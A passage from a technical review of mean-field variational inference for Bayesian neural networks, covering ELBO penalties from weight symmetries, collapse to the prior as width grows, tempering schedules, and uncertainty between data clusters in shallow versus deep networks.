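Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions, so the posterior has many equivalent peaks, and a q that covers only one of them can predict just as well. But covering only one can lower the ELBO, as *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) explains. A Gaussian q centred on one peak has the same expected log-likelihood and makes the same predictions as a mixture that averages q over all orderings of the units, but the mixture matches the posterior better. The mixture's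 ELBO is higher by KL(q ‖ mixture), which lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of orderings. For 50 units, the maximum is about 148.

The single Gaussian's loss affects which Gaussian scores best because it depends on how similar the units are. The loss is zero when all the units have the same distribution, since reordering them then changes nothing, and largest when every unit has a clearly different role. If 39 of the 50 units have switched off and are identical, the maximum loss falls from 148 to about 42. The ELBO therefore favours networks with many identical units, and the simplest way to make units identical is to return them to a prior centred on zero.

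Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, extended the argument to continuous changes that cancel out, such as raising one weight and lowering another. They computed the loss exactly for a linear model in which only the sum of the weights affects the data. One mean-field Gaussian makes the same predictions as the exact posterior on inputs like the training data. In their example with ten identical observations, the loss for that Gaussian grows by about 2.1 with each extra weight. The best-scoring Gaussian can't have a KL term larger than the greatest possible improvement in fit over the prior, which here is about 171 for any number of weights. Beyond about 83 weights, the Gaussian that matches the exact posterior's predictions therefore can't have the highest ELBO.

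For neural networks, the 2021 work proposed a change to the architecture. Each layer also receives the previous layer's values through a fixed random matrix:

h_new = O h + W φ(h) + b

Here h holds the values of the previous layer, φ is the activation, and W and b are the learned weights and biases. Training does not change O, so swapping two units now changes the function. Kurle and colleagues tested this on 128 noisy points from a sinc curve, with five hidden layers of 32 units. The ordinary network underfitted severely, while the one with fixed connections fitted the data well. Its uncertainty away from the data also improved, but they still did not consider it good.

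This is one small test, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry. The fixed connections also give the signal a direct path through the network, which can itself make training easier, and they change the implied prior over functions. The alternative is to keep the network and add the lost amount back to the ELBO. Kurle and colleagues could compute this correction for the linear model, but have not found an efficient way to do so for networks with several layers.

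### Collapse to the prior as the width grows

A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. If the prior keeps the scale of the output steady as the width grows, functions drawn from the prior approach a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which the exact posterior has a formula. The exact posterior of a very wide network approaches the posterior of that process, which fits the data normally.

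Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that for any fixed dataset, the predictions of the mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO converge to those of the prior as the network's width tends to infinity. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, with independent Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise of constant variance. The activation must be odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) and have a limited slope.

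Tanh and the identity, which gives a linear network, are both odd functions. A more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant, and allows an output bias that can still learn the average label. For classification with a logistic likelihood, and for Student-t noise, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to those of the prior. They conjecture that the full distribution also converges to the prior's.

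The proof has three steps.

1. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, and its KL term is zero. The best Gaussian must score at least as well, so its KL term can't exceed the largest possible improvement in fit. That limit depends on the data but not on the width.
2. With an odd activation, incoming weights centred on zero give an average activation of zero. To move the average prediction, the means of both the incoming and the output weights must therefore move. For one hidden layer of M units, the average output at an input x of dimension d is at most 2(1 + ‖x‖/√d) · KL/√M. With the KL term limited, it shrinks to zero as M grows. A longer argument gives a similar result for the variance.
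3. Once the mean and variance match the prior, the fit is no better than the prior's. Nothing is left to offset a positive KL term, so the KL term goes to zero as well.

The second step fails for activations that are not odd, such as ReLU. The average ReLU activation under the prior is positive and varies with the input. If each of the M output weights has a mean of 1/√M, these means add only ½ to the KL term at any width, but they shift the average prediction by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows. Coker and colleagues built a dataset whose labels lie along the resulting curve, and proved that the best mean-field Gaussian for this dataset does not return to the prior.

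Despite this counterexample, ReLU networks can still stay close to the prior. A network with about 4 million ReLU units, trained on two points with labels of −1 and +1, still made predictions close to the prior. On other datasets, wider ReLU networks were sometimes closer to the prior and sometimes further from it, but the fit to the data got worse with width in every case.

The theorem gives little indication of how wide a network must be for the collapse to occur. With L hidden layers and N training examples, the bounds guarantee a collapse only if the width grows faster than N to the power L + 1. For one hidden layer and 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units before constants. In practice, the collapse came at much smaller widths. With two training points, networks of more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within about 0.01 of zero.

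### The cost of moving the mean in a linear network

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out the collapse for the simplest network with a hidden layer, one with no activation function:

f(x) = Σₘ bₘ (aₘ · x)

The network has d inputs and M units. Unit m has a vector of incoming weights aₘ and one output weight bₘ. The prior variance is 1/d for each incoming weight and 1/M for each output weight. The network's function is always a straight line (or a plane), with slopes equal to the sum of bₘaₘ over the units.

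Write μₘ for the mean of aₘ and νₘ for the mean of bₘ. A mean-field Gaussian treats aₘ and bₘ as independent, so the average slope is w = Σₘ νₘμₘ. Moving the means away from zero adds

½ Σₘ ( d ‖μₘ‖² + M νₘ² ) ≥ √(dM) ‖w‖

to the KL term. The inequality holds because half the sum of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers. To produce a slope of a given size, the network therefore has to pay an amount proportional to the square root of its width.

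The gain in fit does not depend on the width. Let v be the noise variance and r the slopes that ordinary least squares would find, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with an average square of 1. Moving the average slope from zero to w then raises the expected log-likelihood by at most (N/v) ‖r‖ ‖w‖. The cost exceeds the gain for every possible slope when

M > N² ‖r‖² / (v² d)

Above this width, every mean in the best mean-field Gaussian is zero, and so is its average prediction at every input.

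Zhang and Randrianarisoa simulated a dataset with 40 examples, 2 inputs and a noise variance of 20, so N/v is 2. The least-squares slope has a length of about 2.06, which puts the threshold at 4 × 4.23 / 2, or about 8.5 units. For a slope of length 1, the gain is at most 4.1, while the penalty is 4.0 with eight units and 4.2 with nine, so a network with nine units is already too wide. Solving the equations for the optimum exactly gives an even lower limit, because zero means are the only solution from six units upwards. By contrast, the exact posterior of a very wide network has an average slope of half the least-squares value.

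The threshold is so low because the dataset is small and very noisy. It grows with the square of N/v, so doubling the number of examples while keeping the same slopes would raise it from 8.5 to 34.

The exact posterior avoids this large KL penalty because its weights can be correlated. If the incoming and output weights of a unit are correlated, the average of bₘaₘ can differ from zero even when both means are zero. A covariance of w/M in every unit produces an average slope of w. For a wide network, this adds about d‖w‖²/(2M) to the KL term for each unit, or d‖w‖²/2 in total, regardless of the width. With two inputs, 10,000 units and a slope of length 1, the penalty is 1 with correlations and 141 without them. So in this network, the KL penalty for fitting the data is too large because the weights are assumed to be independent. Zhang and Randrianarisoa suggest a family with this kind of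 dependence as a next step.

### How fast the temperature must fall with width

A temperature below 1 shrinks the KL term, which reduces the penalty for moving the mean. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how quickly the temperature must fall as the network gets wider. They considered tempered posteriors with T = τ/M^c, where τ and c are positive constants, and found the limit for every value of c. The limit depends on a critical value of τ, τ* = N‖r‖/(v√d), which is 2.91 for the simulated dataset.

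| Rate c | Average prediction | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Zero, as under the prior | Same as the prior |
| 1/2, with τ at least τ* | Zero, as under the prior | Same as the prior |
| 1/2, with τ below τ* | (1 − τ/τ*) times least squares | Same as the prior |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least squares | Same as the prior |
| Exactly 1 | Least squares | Between zero and the prior, depending on τ |
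| Above 1 | Least squares | Zero |

The mean changes at c = 1/2 because the penalty for moving it is now T√(dM)‖w‖, which grows with the width when c is below 1/2 and vanishes when c is above 1/2. Even when c is above 1/2, a single unit produces the whole average prediction and all the others keep a mean of zero, which is an extreme form of overpruning.

All M units contribute to the variance, each very little, so the data only weakly affect the variance of any one unit. The size of this effect relative to the prior depends on N/(vMT), so the effect disappears as M goes to infinity unless T falls at least as fast as 1/M.

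No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. The exact mean lies between zero and the least-squares prediction, and a schedule can produce such a mean only at c = 1/2. The exact variance lies between zero and the prior variance, and producing such a variance requires c = 1. A temperature low enough to correct the variance removes the prior's influence on the mean.

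At one test input in the simulation, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. With c = 1/2 and the best τ, the limiting mean is correct but the variance is 0.5, twice the exact value. With c = 1 and the best τ, the variance is correct but the mean is 2.05, also double. For 10,000 units, the temperatures in these two cases are about 0.015 and 0.00026, respectively.

Real networks may be too narrow to show such sharp boundaries. At c = 0.95 the variance should return to 0.5 in the infinite-width limit. In the simulation it fell to 0.29 at around 1,000 units and had risen only to 0.36 at 268 million. The results also apply only to tempering the likelihood. In linear regression a cold posterior can correct the variance without moving the mean, but nobody has yet worked out the effect of a cold posterior in a wide network.

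### The best-scoring distribution may not be the trained one

All these theorems describe the distribution with the highest ELBO, which training may never reach. Zhang and Randrianarisoa say that whether training reaches it is a separate question. Stopping before that point can improve predictions, as it did for the Boston network, which predicted better partway through training than at the end.

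Some evidence suggests that small networks do reach the collapsed solution. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) trained networks with 125 to 32,000 units on datasets of at most 27 points in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, which contains an earlier version of the width theorem. Starting from very small variances, or from means that already fitted the data, made little difference to the results.

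Shen and colleagues nevertheless trained large networks successfully with a mean-field Gaussian. Their networks and datasets may not meet the theorems' conditions, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum. In the second case, a better optimiser would make the predictions worse.

### Changing the prior, the likelihood or the KL term

If the KL term holds the means too close to zero, one remedy is a prior whose mean isn't fixed at zero. Tomczak and colleagues gave the prior of each weight its own unknown mean, with a Gaussian distribution over that mean. They derived the best distribution for these prior means in closed form and substituted it into the ELBO. In the resulting objective, the penalty on the squared mean of each weight is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, for which they suggest 0.05. The penalty on the variances is unchanged, whereas tempering shrinks both penalties.

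The new prior improved predictions considerably. The table gives results on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 400 units, all with independent Gaussian weights.

| Method | Test error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mean-field | 2.42% | 0.094 |
| KL term halved | 2.43% | 0.092 |
| Fixed variances | 1.67% | 0.052 |
| Learned prior means | 1.34% | 0.047 |

In a ResNet-18, a much deeper image classifier, learned prior means cut the error on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) from 22.9% to 13.3%, compared with 15.3% for a point estimate. On STL10, another image collection, learned prior means had a lower error than the standard mean-field Gaussian (39.8% against 66.6%), but the point estimate had the lowest, at 29.3%.

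Units still switched off with the new prior, but they did less harm. In a small ReLU network, Tomczak and colleagues found that the biases of unused units had moved to about −2. A ReLU unit with a bias this low outputs zero most of the time, so it no longer adds noise. The biases could move that far only because the new prior puts a weaker penalty on the means.

The linear network may explain why halving the KL term did so little. A temperature of 1/2 only quadruples that network's width threshold, while multiplying the penalty on the means by 0.05 raises it by a factor of 400, from 8.5 units to about 3,400. With any fixed factor, the linear network still collapses once it is wide enough.

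One of the comparisons also suggests a failure of optimisation. Tomczak and colleagues tried learning the prior means by gradient steps instead of by formula. The ELBO in that version is highest when each prior mean equals the mean of its weight, which removes the penalty altogether. But the results were almost identical to those with a fixed prior. LeNet, a small image network, had an error on MNIST of 1.53% with gradient steps, 1.51% with the fixed prior and 0.67% with the formula. The prior means had probably moved too little during training, but the two objectives differ slightly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

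A second remedy is to multiply the log-likelihood by the number of weights per training example. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* tests this on a ResNet-50 with more than a million weights, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which puts the equivalent temperature below 0.001. Accuracy was 87.3% with the multiplied likelihood and 28.6% with the ordinary ELBO. The less accurate network had the higher ELBO over a range of prior variances, so a better optimiser for the ordinary ELBO would not have helped. But these networks used a single variance for all weights, which is more restrictive than the mean-field Gaussian, so the result may not fully carry over to mean-field networks.

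The extra weight also made it possible to learn the prior variances during training. Searching for good values with ordinary training took 88.5 hours on the full dataset, while the new method took 2.2 hours for comparable accuracy. Its uncertainty is less reliable, though. In a test on a noisy sine curve, the uncertainty was close to that of the exact posterior near the data but too small far from the data. According to Zhang and Randrianarisoa, this weighting amounts to a schedule with c = 1, so in a wide linear network its average prediction matches that of least squares. For their simulated dataset, their formula gives a limiting variance of about 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the exact posterior and 0.5 for the prior.

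Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, go further and drop the KL term completely. They start the Gaussian at the prior and maximise only the expected log-likelihood. The variances don't have to shrink to zero, because a single setting of the weights that fits the data perfectly is only one of the optima. An overparametrised network has many others, in which the weights still vary in ways that don't change its predictions on the training data. Which optimum training reaches depends on where it starts.

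For linear models with more weights than examples, they prove that gradient descent finds the optimum closest to the starting distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians with independent weights, the square of this distance is the sum of the squared changes in the means and standard deviations. Directions that the data don't constrain therefore keep the spread of the prior. In regression, the fitted distribution's predictions match the training labels exactly, with no variance, even if the labels are noisy, whereas the exact posterior would remain uncertain.

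Wenger and colleagues expect gradient descent to have a more complicated effect in deep networks. They report performance competitive with other Bayesian methods on several benchmarks, with little more computation than ordinary training. The distribution that training finds now depends on the starting variances and on how the learning rates scale with width, and the objective no longer has a single best distribution. The difference between two ELBOs therefore can't measure how well the optimiser has done.

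## Independent weights in shallow and deep networks

Making a network wider can cause a mean-field Gaussian to ignore the data, and two papers from 2020 reach different conclusions about whether making it deeper helps. Foong and colleagues found that mean-field networks are too confident in the gap between two groups of data points, and that extra layers did not fix this in practice. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks hardly need correlated weights. These findings only partly conflict, because Farquhar and colleagues mostly study which predictions a mean-field Gaussian can express, while the failures in deep networks concern which of those predictions result from maximising the ELBO.

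### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose that all the training inputs lie close to −1 or +1. A good network is confident near both clusters and less confident between them, where many different curves would fit. To behave like this, its weights have to vary together. Take three ReLU units with output weights a, b and c:

f(x) = a · ReLU(x + 1) + b · ReLU(x) + c · ReLU(x − 1)

If b = −2a and c = a, this function is a triangle of height a between −1 and +1, and zero everywhere else. If a has a variance of 1, the output at x = 0 also has a variance of 1, but the output at the data does not change. If the three weights are instead independent, the output at 0 is still a and the output at 1 is 2a + b, so the variance at 1 is at least four times the variance at 0. The output of these units can then be uncertain in the gap only if it is even more uncertain at the data on the right.

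Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *‘In-Between’ Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this by fitting a network of 50 tanh units to noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap in the middle of the data. The mean-field Gaussian's error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data. HMC, the reference for the true posterior, gave wider error bars in the gap. So did a Gaussian with correlations between all the weights, although its error bars were slightly too wide at the data.

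They then built a version of the test from the UCI regression datasets. For each input, they sorted the records by that input, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On the energy and naval datasets, the mean-field Gaussian did about as badly as a point estimate. Its log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units below that of the linearised Laplace approximation, which puts a correlated Gaussian around a trained network and treats the network as linear there. With ordinary random test sets, the mean-field Gaussian had been one of the two best methods. Random test sets contain few points in large gaps, so they can easily miss this kind of overconfidence.

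### The theorem for one hidden layer

In their longer paper, Foong and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable in some simple cases. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, of any width, and every possible mean-field Gaussian over the weights. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, one on each side of it, and a third input r on the same line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

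Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

The same bound holds on any line parallel to one of the input axes, with distances measured from the point where that input is zero. If the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 at both p and q, it is at most 0.14 at r.

The proof splits the variance into the part that remains when the first-layer weights are fixed and the part that those weights cause. Write aᵢ for the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ for its output weight and b for the output bias. Because the weights are independent, the variance is a sum over units:

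Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · E[ReLU(aᵢ)²] + Var(b) + Σᵢ E[wᵢ]² · Var[ReLU(aᵢ)]

Correlated weights would add covariances between units to this sum. Some of those covariances can be negative, which is how the triangle's variance cancels at the data. With independent weights, every term is positive and the proof can bound each one separately.

1. The square of a ReLU is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex. A convex function is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two, and averaging or adding convex functions keeps them convex.
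2. The variance of ReLU(aᵢ) is not convex. But on the lines in the theorem, it rises with distance from the origin on the side where the unit's average input increases, and it is never larger at the mirror-image point on the other side. At r it is therefore no larger than at p for some units, and no larger than at q for the others.
3. Adding up these bounds gives the sum of the two variances.

Foong and colleagues also checked the limit numerically. They ignored the ELBO and trained a network of 50 units to match a target variance curve with a peak in the gap. The variance of the best fit was still too low in the gap and too high outside it. For dropout used as approximate inference, they proved the stricter limit that the variance is convex along every line, as long as the inputs are not dropped.

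Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so the theorem reveals an error only if the network's exact posterior behaves differently. To check this, Foong and colleagues used two clusters of points in two dimensions and a network of 50 ReLU units. They ran HMC, and also computed the exact posterior of the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. The two agreed almost perfectly, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field Gaussian's uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at the data. Since it used the same model and prior as HMC, its overconfidence came from the approximation.

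### Two hidden layers can express the gap, but training did not find it

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a mean-field Gaussian over a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance, as closely as one likes, on any bounded and closed region of inputs. They call this a universality result. Their construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

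f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(a₁(x)) + w₂ · ReLU(a₂(x)) + b

The weights in the earlier layers have almost no variance, so a₁ and a₂ are practically fixed functions of the input, and a wide first layer can give them any shape. Foong and colleagues choose a₁ to be the desired mean, shifted so that it is never negative, and a₂ to be the desired standard deviation. They fix w₁ near 1 and use b to undo the shift. They give w₂ mean 0 and variance 1, so it doesn't change the mean of the output and contributes a standard deviation of exactly a₂(x). For the network to be confident at the data and uncertain in the gap, a₂ could be 0.1 at the data and 2 in the gap.

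But when Foong and colleagues maximised the ELBO, they did not get such solutions. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two clusters, and measured the uncertainty at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. Between the clusters, the mean-field Gaussian's standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. At the clusters, it was somewhat too large. Mean-field linear regression similarly gives too much variance along the data and too little across it. Extra depth did not help. A prior with a smaller variance reduced the overconfidence in the gap but made the predictions at the data even less certain, especially in deeper networks.

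The reference is less reliable for deeper networks. HMC agreed with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, but Foong and colleagues could not ensure that HMC converged for deeper networks, so those comparisons rely on the infinite-width limit alone.

To test whether the optimiser was to blame, they started another network from a good solution. They first fitted the mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers directly to those of the exact Gaussian process for 50,000 steps. Then they replaced this objective with the ELBO in stages, and finished with 100,000 steps on the ELBO alone. The final network again lacked uncertainty in the gap, and they concluded that the objective is at least partly at fault. Still, training may have missed a better distribution with a higher ELBO, as with Trippe and Turner's networks that started from the true weights.

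The form of the ELBO may explain why the good solution did not last. The expected log-likelihood depends only on the outputs at the training inputs, so having the right uncertainty in the gap does not improve it. The KL penalty compares distributions over weights, not functions, and the construction above needs nearly all its weights to be precise. With a prior variance of 1, holding a weight at a standard deviation of 0.001 adds about 6.4 to the penalty even if its mean is zero, so a thousand such weights would add about 6,400.

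### Choosing which data to label

The missing uncertainty can do practical harm. In active learning, a model selects the examples it would learn most from, and someone then labels them. Foong and colleagues tried this on the naval dataset, which has 11,934 records with 14 inputs each. They started with 5 labelled records, added the record with the highest predictive variance, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

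| Method and choice of records | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, by uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer and trained on randomly chosen records, the mean-field network did nearly as well as the Gaussian process. When it selected records by its own uncertainty, it ended up little better than predicting zero. The naval records form clusters, and the network never selected any from the clusters closest to the centre of the data because its uncertainty was lowest there, as the theorem would suggest.

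Selecting records by the network's uncertainty did less harm as depth increased, but even at four layers it was only as good as random selection. With the Gaussian process, it cut the error by a factor of three. Active learning is an imperfect test, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar's 2022 thesis, warns that the usual set-ups can distort comparisons for reasons unrelated to the quality of the posterior. In this experiment, though, the pattern of selected records makes the explanation more convincing than the error figures alone would.

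### Products of independent weights are correlated

Farquhar and colleagues point out that most users care about the distribution over predictions, not over weights. A shallow network may need complicated weight distributions to produce rich predictions, but a deeper one might produce the same predictions from simple ones.

Their main argument uses networks without activation functions, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Two layers with matrices A and B are equivalent to one layer with the product M = AB. For 2 by 2 matrices, the top row of M is

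m₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

m₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

Suppose that all eight entries of A and B are independent, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Both m₁₁ and m₁₂ contain a₁₁ and a₁₂, so a high draw of a₁₁ tends to raise both. Their covariance is

Cov(m₁₁, m₁₂) = Var(a₁₁) E[b₁₁] E[b₁₂] + Var(a₁₂) E[b₂₁] E[b₂₂] = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Each entry of M has a variance of 2.5, so the correlation is 0.4. Two layers with independent weights produce this distribution, but a single layer could have it only if its weights were correlated.

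The entries in opposite corners, m₁₁ and m₂₂, share no factors, so they are uncorrelated. Multiplying M by a third independent matrix with the same means and variances gives a product whose corresponding entries have a correlation of about 0.15. Farquhar and colleagues prove that every pair of entries can be correlated in a product of three or more matrices of any size.

They also show that three layers can reproduce any matrix-variate Gaussian, a popular family in which the covariance between two weights is the product of a term for their rows and a term for their columns. The construction fixes the outer two matrices and makes the entries of the middle one independent. But three layers can't reproduce every possible set of correlations. For 16 by 16 matrices, three mean-field layers have 1,536 adjustable means and variances, while a single layer with a full covariance matrix has 33,152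 adjustable means, variances and covariances.

If every entry of A and B has mean zero, the covariances between different entries of M are all zero. As the previous section described, maximising the ELBO pulled the means of wide networks to zero, which would remove these correlations.

Linear networks also can't settle the question of uncertainty in the gap between clusters, because the variance of a random linear function is convex in its input, whatever the correlations between its weights. No linear network of any depth can therefore be less certain between two clusters than at both of them. Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to networks with ReLU-like units, which are linear within a small region around each input. They multiplied the matrices for that region in networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and found many correlations in the product. But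 these correlations only describe the function around one input, and uncertainty in a gap depends on how the function changes from one region to the next.

### Matching the whole predictive distribution

Farquhar and colleagues also have a universality result, which applies directly to non-linear networks. The theorem of Foong and colleagues covers only the mean and variance of the prediction, which can be the same for distributions with very different shapes. Farquhar and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers the whole predictive distribution at each input, for regression problems in which the density of that distribution is continuous and never zero. It also requires two hidden layers, and the second may have to be extremely wide.

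The first layer passes on the input almost unchanged, along with a Gaussian random number z that comes from a single random bias. The second layer computes a function that turns z into a draw from the desired distribution. For example, if the prediction should be near −1 or near +1 with equal probability, a steep function can map negative values of z close to −1 and positive values close to +1. So a Gaussian over the weights, which has a single peak, can produce a predictive distribution with two peaks.

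As in the earlier construction, most weights need very small variances. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this might make the ELBO very low, and that their proof therefore doesn't show that variational inference would find such a solution. They used experiments to investigate whether it would.

### Sampling the posterior of small networks

Their first experiment tested whether the true posterior becomes closer to mean-field as depth increases. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers to separate two interlocking crescents of points, using 500 training examples, and adjusted the widths so that every network had about 1,000 weights. For each depth, they ran HMC 20 times and kept 1,000 samples from each run. They identified the dominant peak in the samples, fitted it with a Gaussian that included all correlations between weights, and measured how much worse the best mean-field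 version was.

The loss from ignoring correlations was large with one hidden layer and fell rapidly with depth. This held for two measures of distance and for networks with ReLU, two milder versions of ReLU, or no activation. The results for the deepest ReLU networks are doubtful, because the accuracy of the samples fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 92.7% with seven and 74.6% with ten. With one of the milder activations, however, accuracy stayed above 98% at every depth, and this loss still fell rapidly.

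Unlike comparisons of test scores, this is evidence about the true posterior. However, the covariance matrix of 1,000 weights has about 500,000 distinct entries, far more than 1,000 samples can estimate reliably. The numbers of weights and samples were about the same at each depth, so this problem affects the absolute values more than the trend. Farquhar and colleagues also started every run at the optimum of a mean-field Gaussian, so the samples may have stayed near a peak that such a Gaussian fits well. They were looking for such peaks, since variational inference needs only one, but the results don't show that the posterior as a whole is close to mean-field.

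The thesis also checks larger networks, using HMC samples published by another group. In a network for classifying film reviews, most layers had nearly uncorrelated weights. In ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, the early layers also had nearly uncorrelated weights, but the middle and later layers had more correlations. Some of those correlations may be estimation errors, because there were only 150 samples per run for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The thesis concludes that mean-field suits some architectures better than others, which is more cautious than the argument from depth alone.

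### Diagonal and structured covariances on images

If correlations mattered in deep networks, adding them should improve predictions. Farquhar and colleagues first tested this on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, with networks only four units wide. A Gaussian with correlations within each layer did better than the mean-field version in networks with one hidden layer, but no better in deeper ones. Many runs failed to train, so they compared the best 10 of 100 runs for each method.

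For larger networks, they used published results and some of their own runs. Most of the comparisons use SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through near the end of training. Its diagonal version treats the weights as independent, and its structured version adds a limited number of correlations. On CIFAR-100, they found no visible difference in accuracy or negative log-likelihood between the two versions at various network depths. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell lists the diagonal version first.

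| Dataset and network | Methods | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | VOGN / Noisy K-FAC | 67.4% / 66.4% | 1.37 / 1.44 | 0.029 / 0.080 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | SWAG | 78.6% / 78.6% | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.046 / 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | SWAG | 80.0% / 79.1% | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.057 / 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SWAG | 93.7% / 93.6% | 0.220 / 0.202 | 0.027 / 0.016 |
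| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | SWAG | 96.0% / 96.0% | 0.125 / 0.123 | 0.008 / 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | SWAG | 96.4% / 96.3% | 0.108 / 0.112 | 0.005 / 0.009 |

Accuracy barely depends on the correlations. The structured version of SWAG is better calibrated in four of the five SWAG comparisons, and on ImageNet it cuts the calibration error by half or more, although Farquhar and colleagues call the differences in calibration marginal too. Correlations therefore seem to matter somewhat more for calibration than for accuracy.

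None of these rows fully tests the variational family. The two versions of SWAG share a training run, which isolates the effect of the covariance, but SWAG doesn't maximise an ELBO. VOGN (a predecessor of IVON) and Noisy K-FAC (which fits a matrix-variate Gaussian) are variational methods, but they use different optimisers, so VOGN's advantage may have nothing to do with the family. A later section covers more recent work that has fitted correlated posteriors to much larger networks.

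### What the family can express and what the ELBO selects

The proofs in the two papers are compatible, as Farquhar and colleagues say. With one hidden layer, the mean-field family excludes the right uncertainty in some cases, but with two it contains distributions that give the right predictions at each input, if the network is wide enough. It remains disputed whether maximising the ELBO leads to those distributions. To investigate this, Foong and colleagues compared predictions with the exact posterior on small regression problems, while Farquhar and colleagues relied mainly on test scores for large classifiers. Both sets of results can be right, because a mean-field classifier can score well on photographs similar to its training data and still be too confident far from them.

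Farquhar and colleagues also list reasons why the one-layer theorem may matter less in large problems. It bounds the variance of a network's outputs, not of the labels that a classifier chooses. It holds only on certain lines, so shifting or rotating the inputs changes where it applies. Inside a box centred on the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A 10-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance in the middle could in principle be 1,024 times the average at the corners. But the problem seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers. Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions, where the theorem doesn't cover the lines between them, and mean-field networks with one and three hidden layers still had too little uncertainty in the gaps.

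Farquhar and colleagues present a counterexample on the toy problem itself. They trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 1,500 points from two separate intervals of a sine curve. The network was clearly less certain in the gap between the intervals, though not as uncertain as HMC. A network with only one hidden layer was not clearly less certain there.

The plot comes from a single training run at a temperature of 65, chosen from a range between 0.1 and 100. On the usual definition of temperature, this gives the 1,500 points about as much weight as 23 points would have at a temperature of 1, so the network stays much closer to its prior than it would at that temperature. The prior was also wide, with a variance of 1 for every weight. Foong and colleagues calculate that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, such a prior gives the output a standard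 deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. They scaled their own priors to avoid this and did not change the temperature.

One run like this proves that a deep mean-field network can be uncertain in a gap, and Farquhar and colleagues claim no more than that. It can't show how often training at T = 1 would produce such a network, or whether the amount of uncertainty is right, since a network that stays near a very wide prior is uncertain almost everywhere. The failures in the other paper are also limited evidence, because although they cover up to ten layers and two scales of prior, they come only from small networks and few data points.

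Shen and colleagues, who developed IVON, list the work of Foong and colleagues among the studies that made people doubt variational learning. The theorem doesn't apply to the deep networks that Shen and colleagues trained, and accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure uncertainty in a gap. IVON's successes are therefore compatible with both papers.

Farquhar also concedes in his thesis that practitioners rarely use mean-field variational inference, because it performs poorly. He argues that the mean-field family is rich enough for deep networks, so he attributes the poor results to training, specifically to the noisy gradients that come from sampling high-dimensional Gaussians.

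## Noisy gradients from high-dimensional Gaussians

Bayes by Backprop estimates each gradient from randomly drawn weights. *Beyond Discrete Support in Large-scale Bayesian Deep Learning* (Farquhar, Osborne and Gal, 2020) argues that in a large network these draws lie so far from the mean, and from one another, that the gradients become too noisy for training to work. The paper calls this the "soap bubble" problem and replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that avoids it. The resulting networks trained much more reliably than plain mean-field ones. But the replacement changes the variational family as well as the noise, so this improvement alone can't show that noise caused the poor training.

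### Why the draws lie in a thin shell

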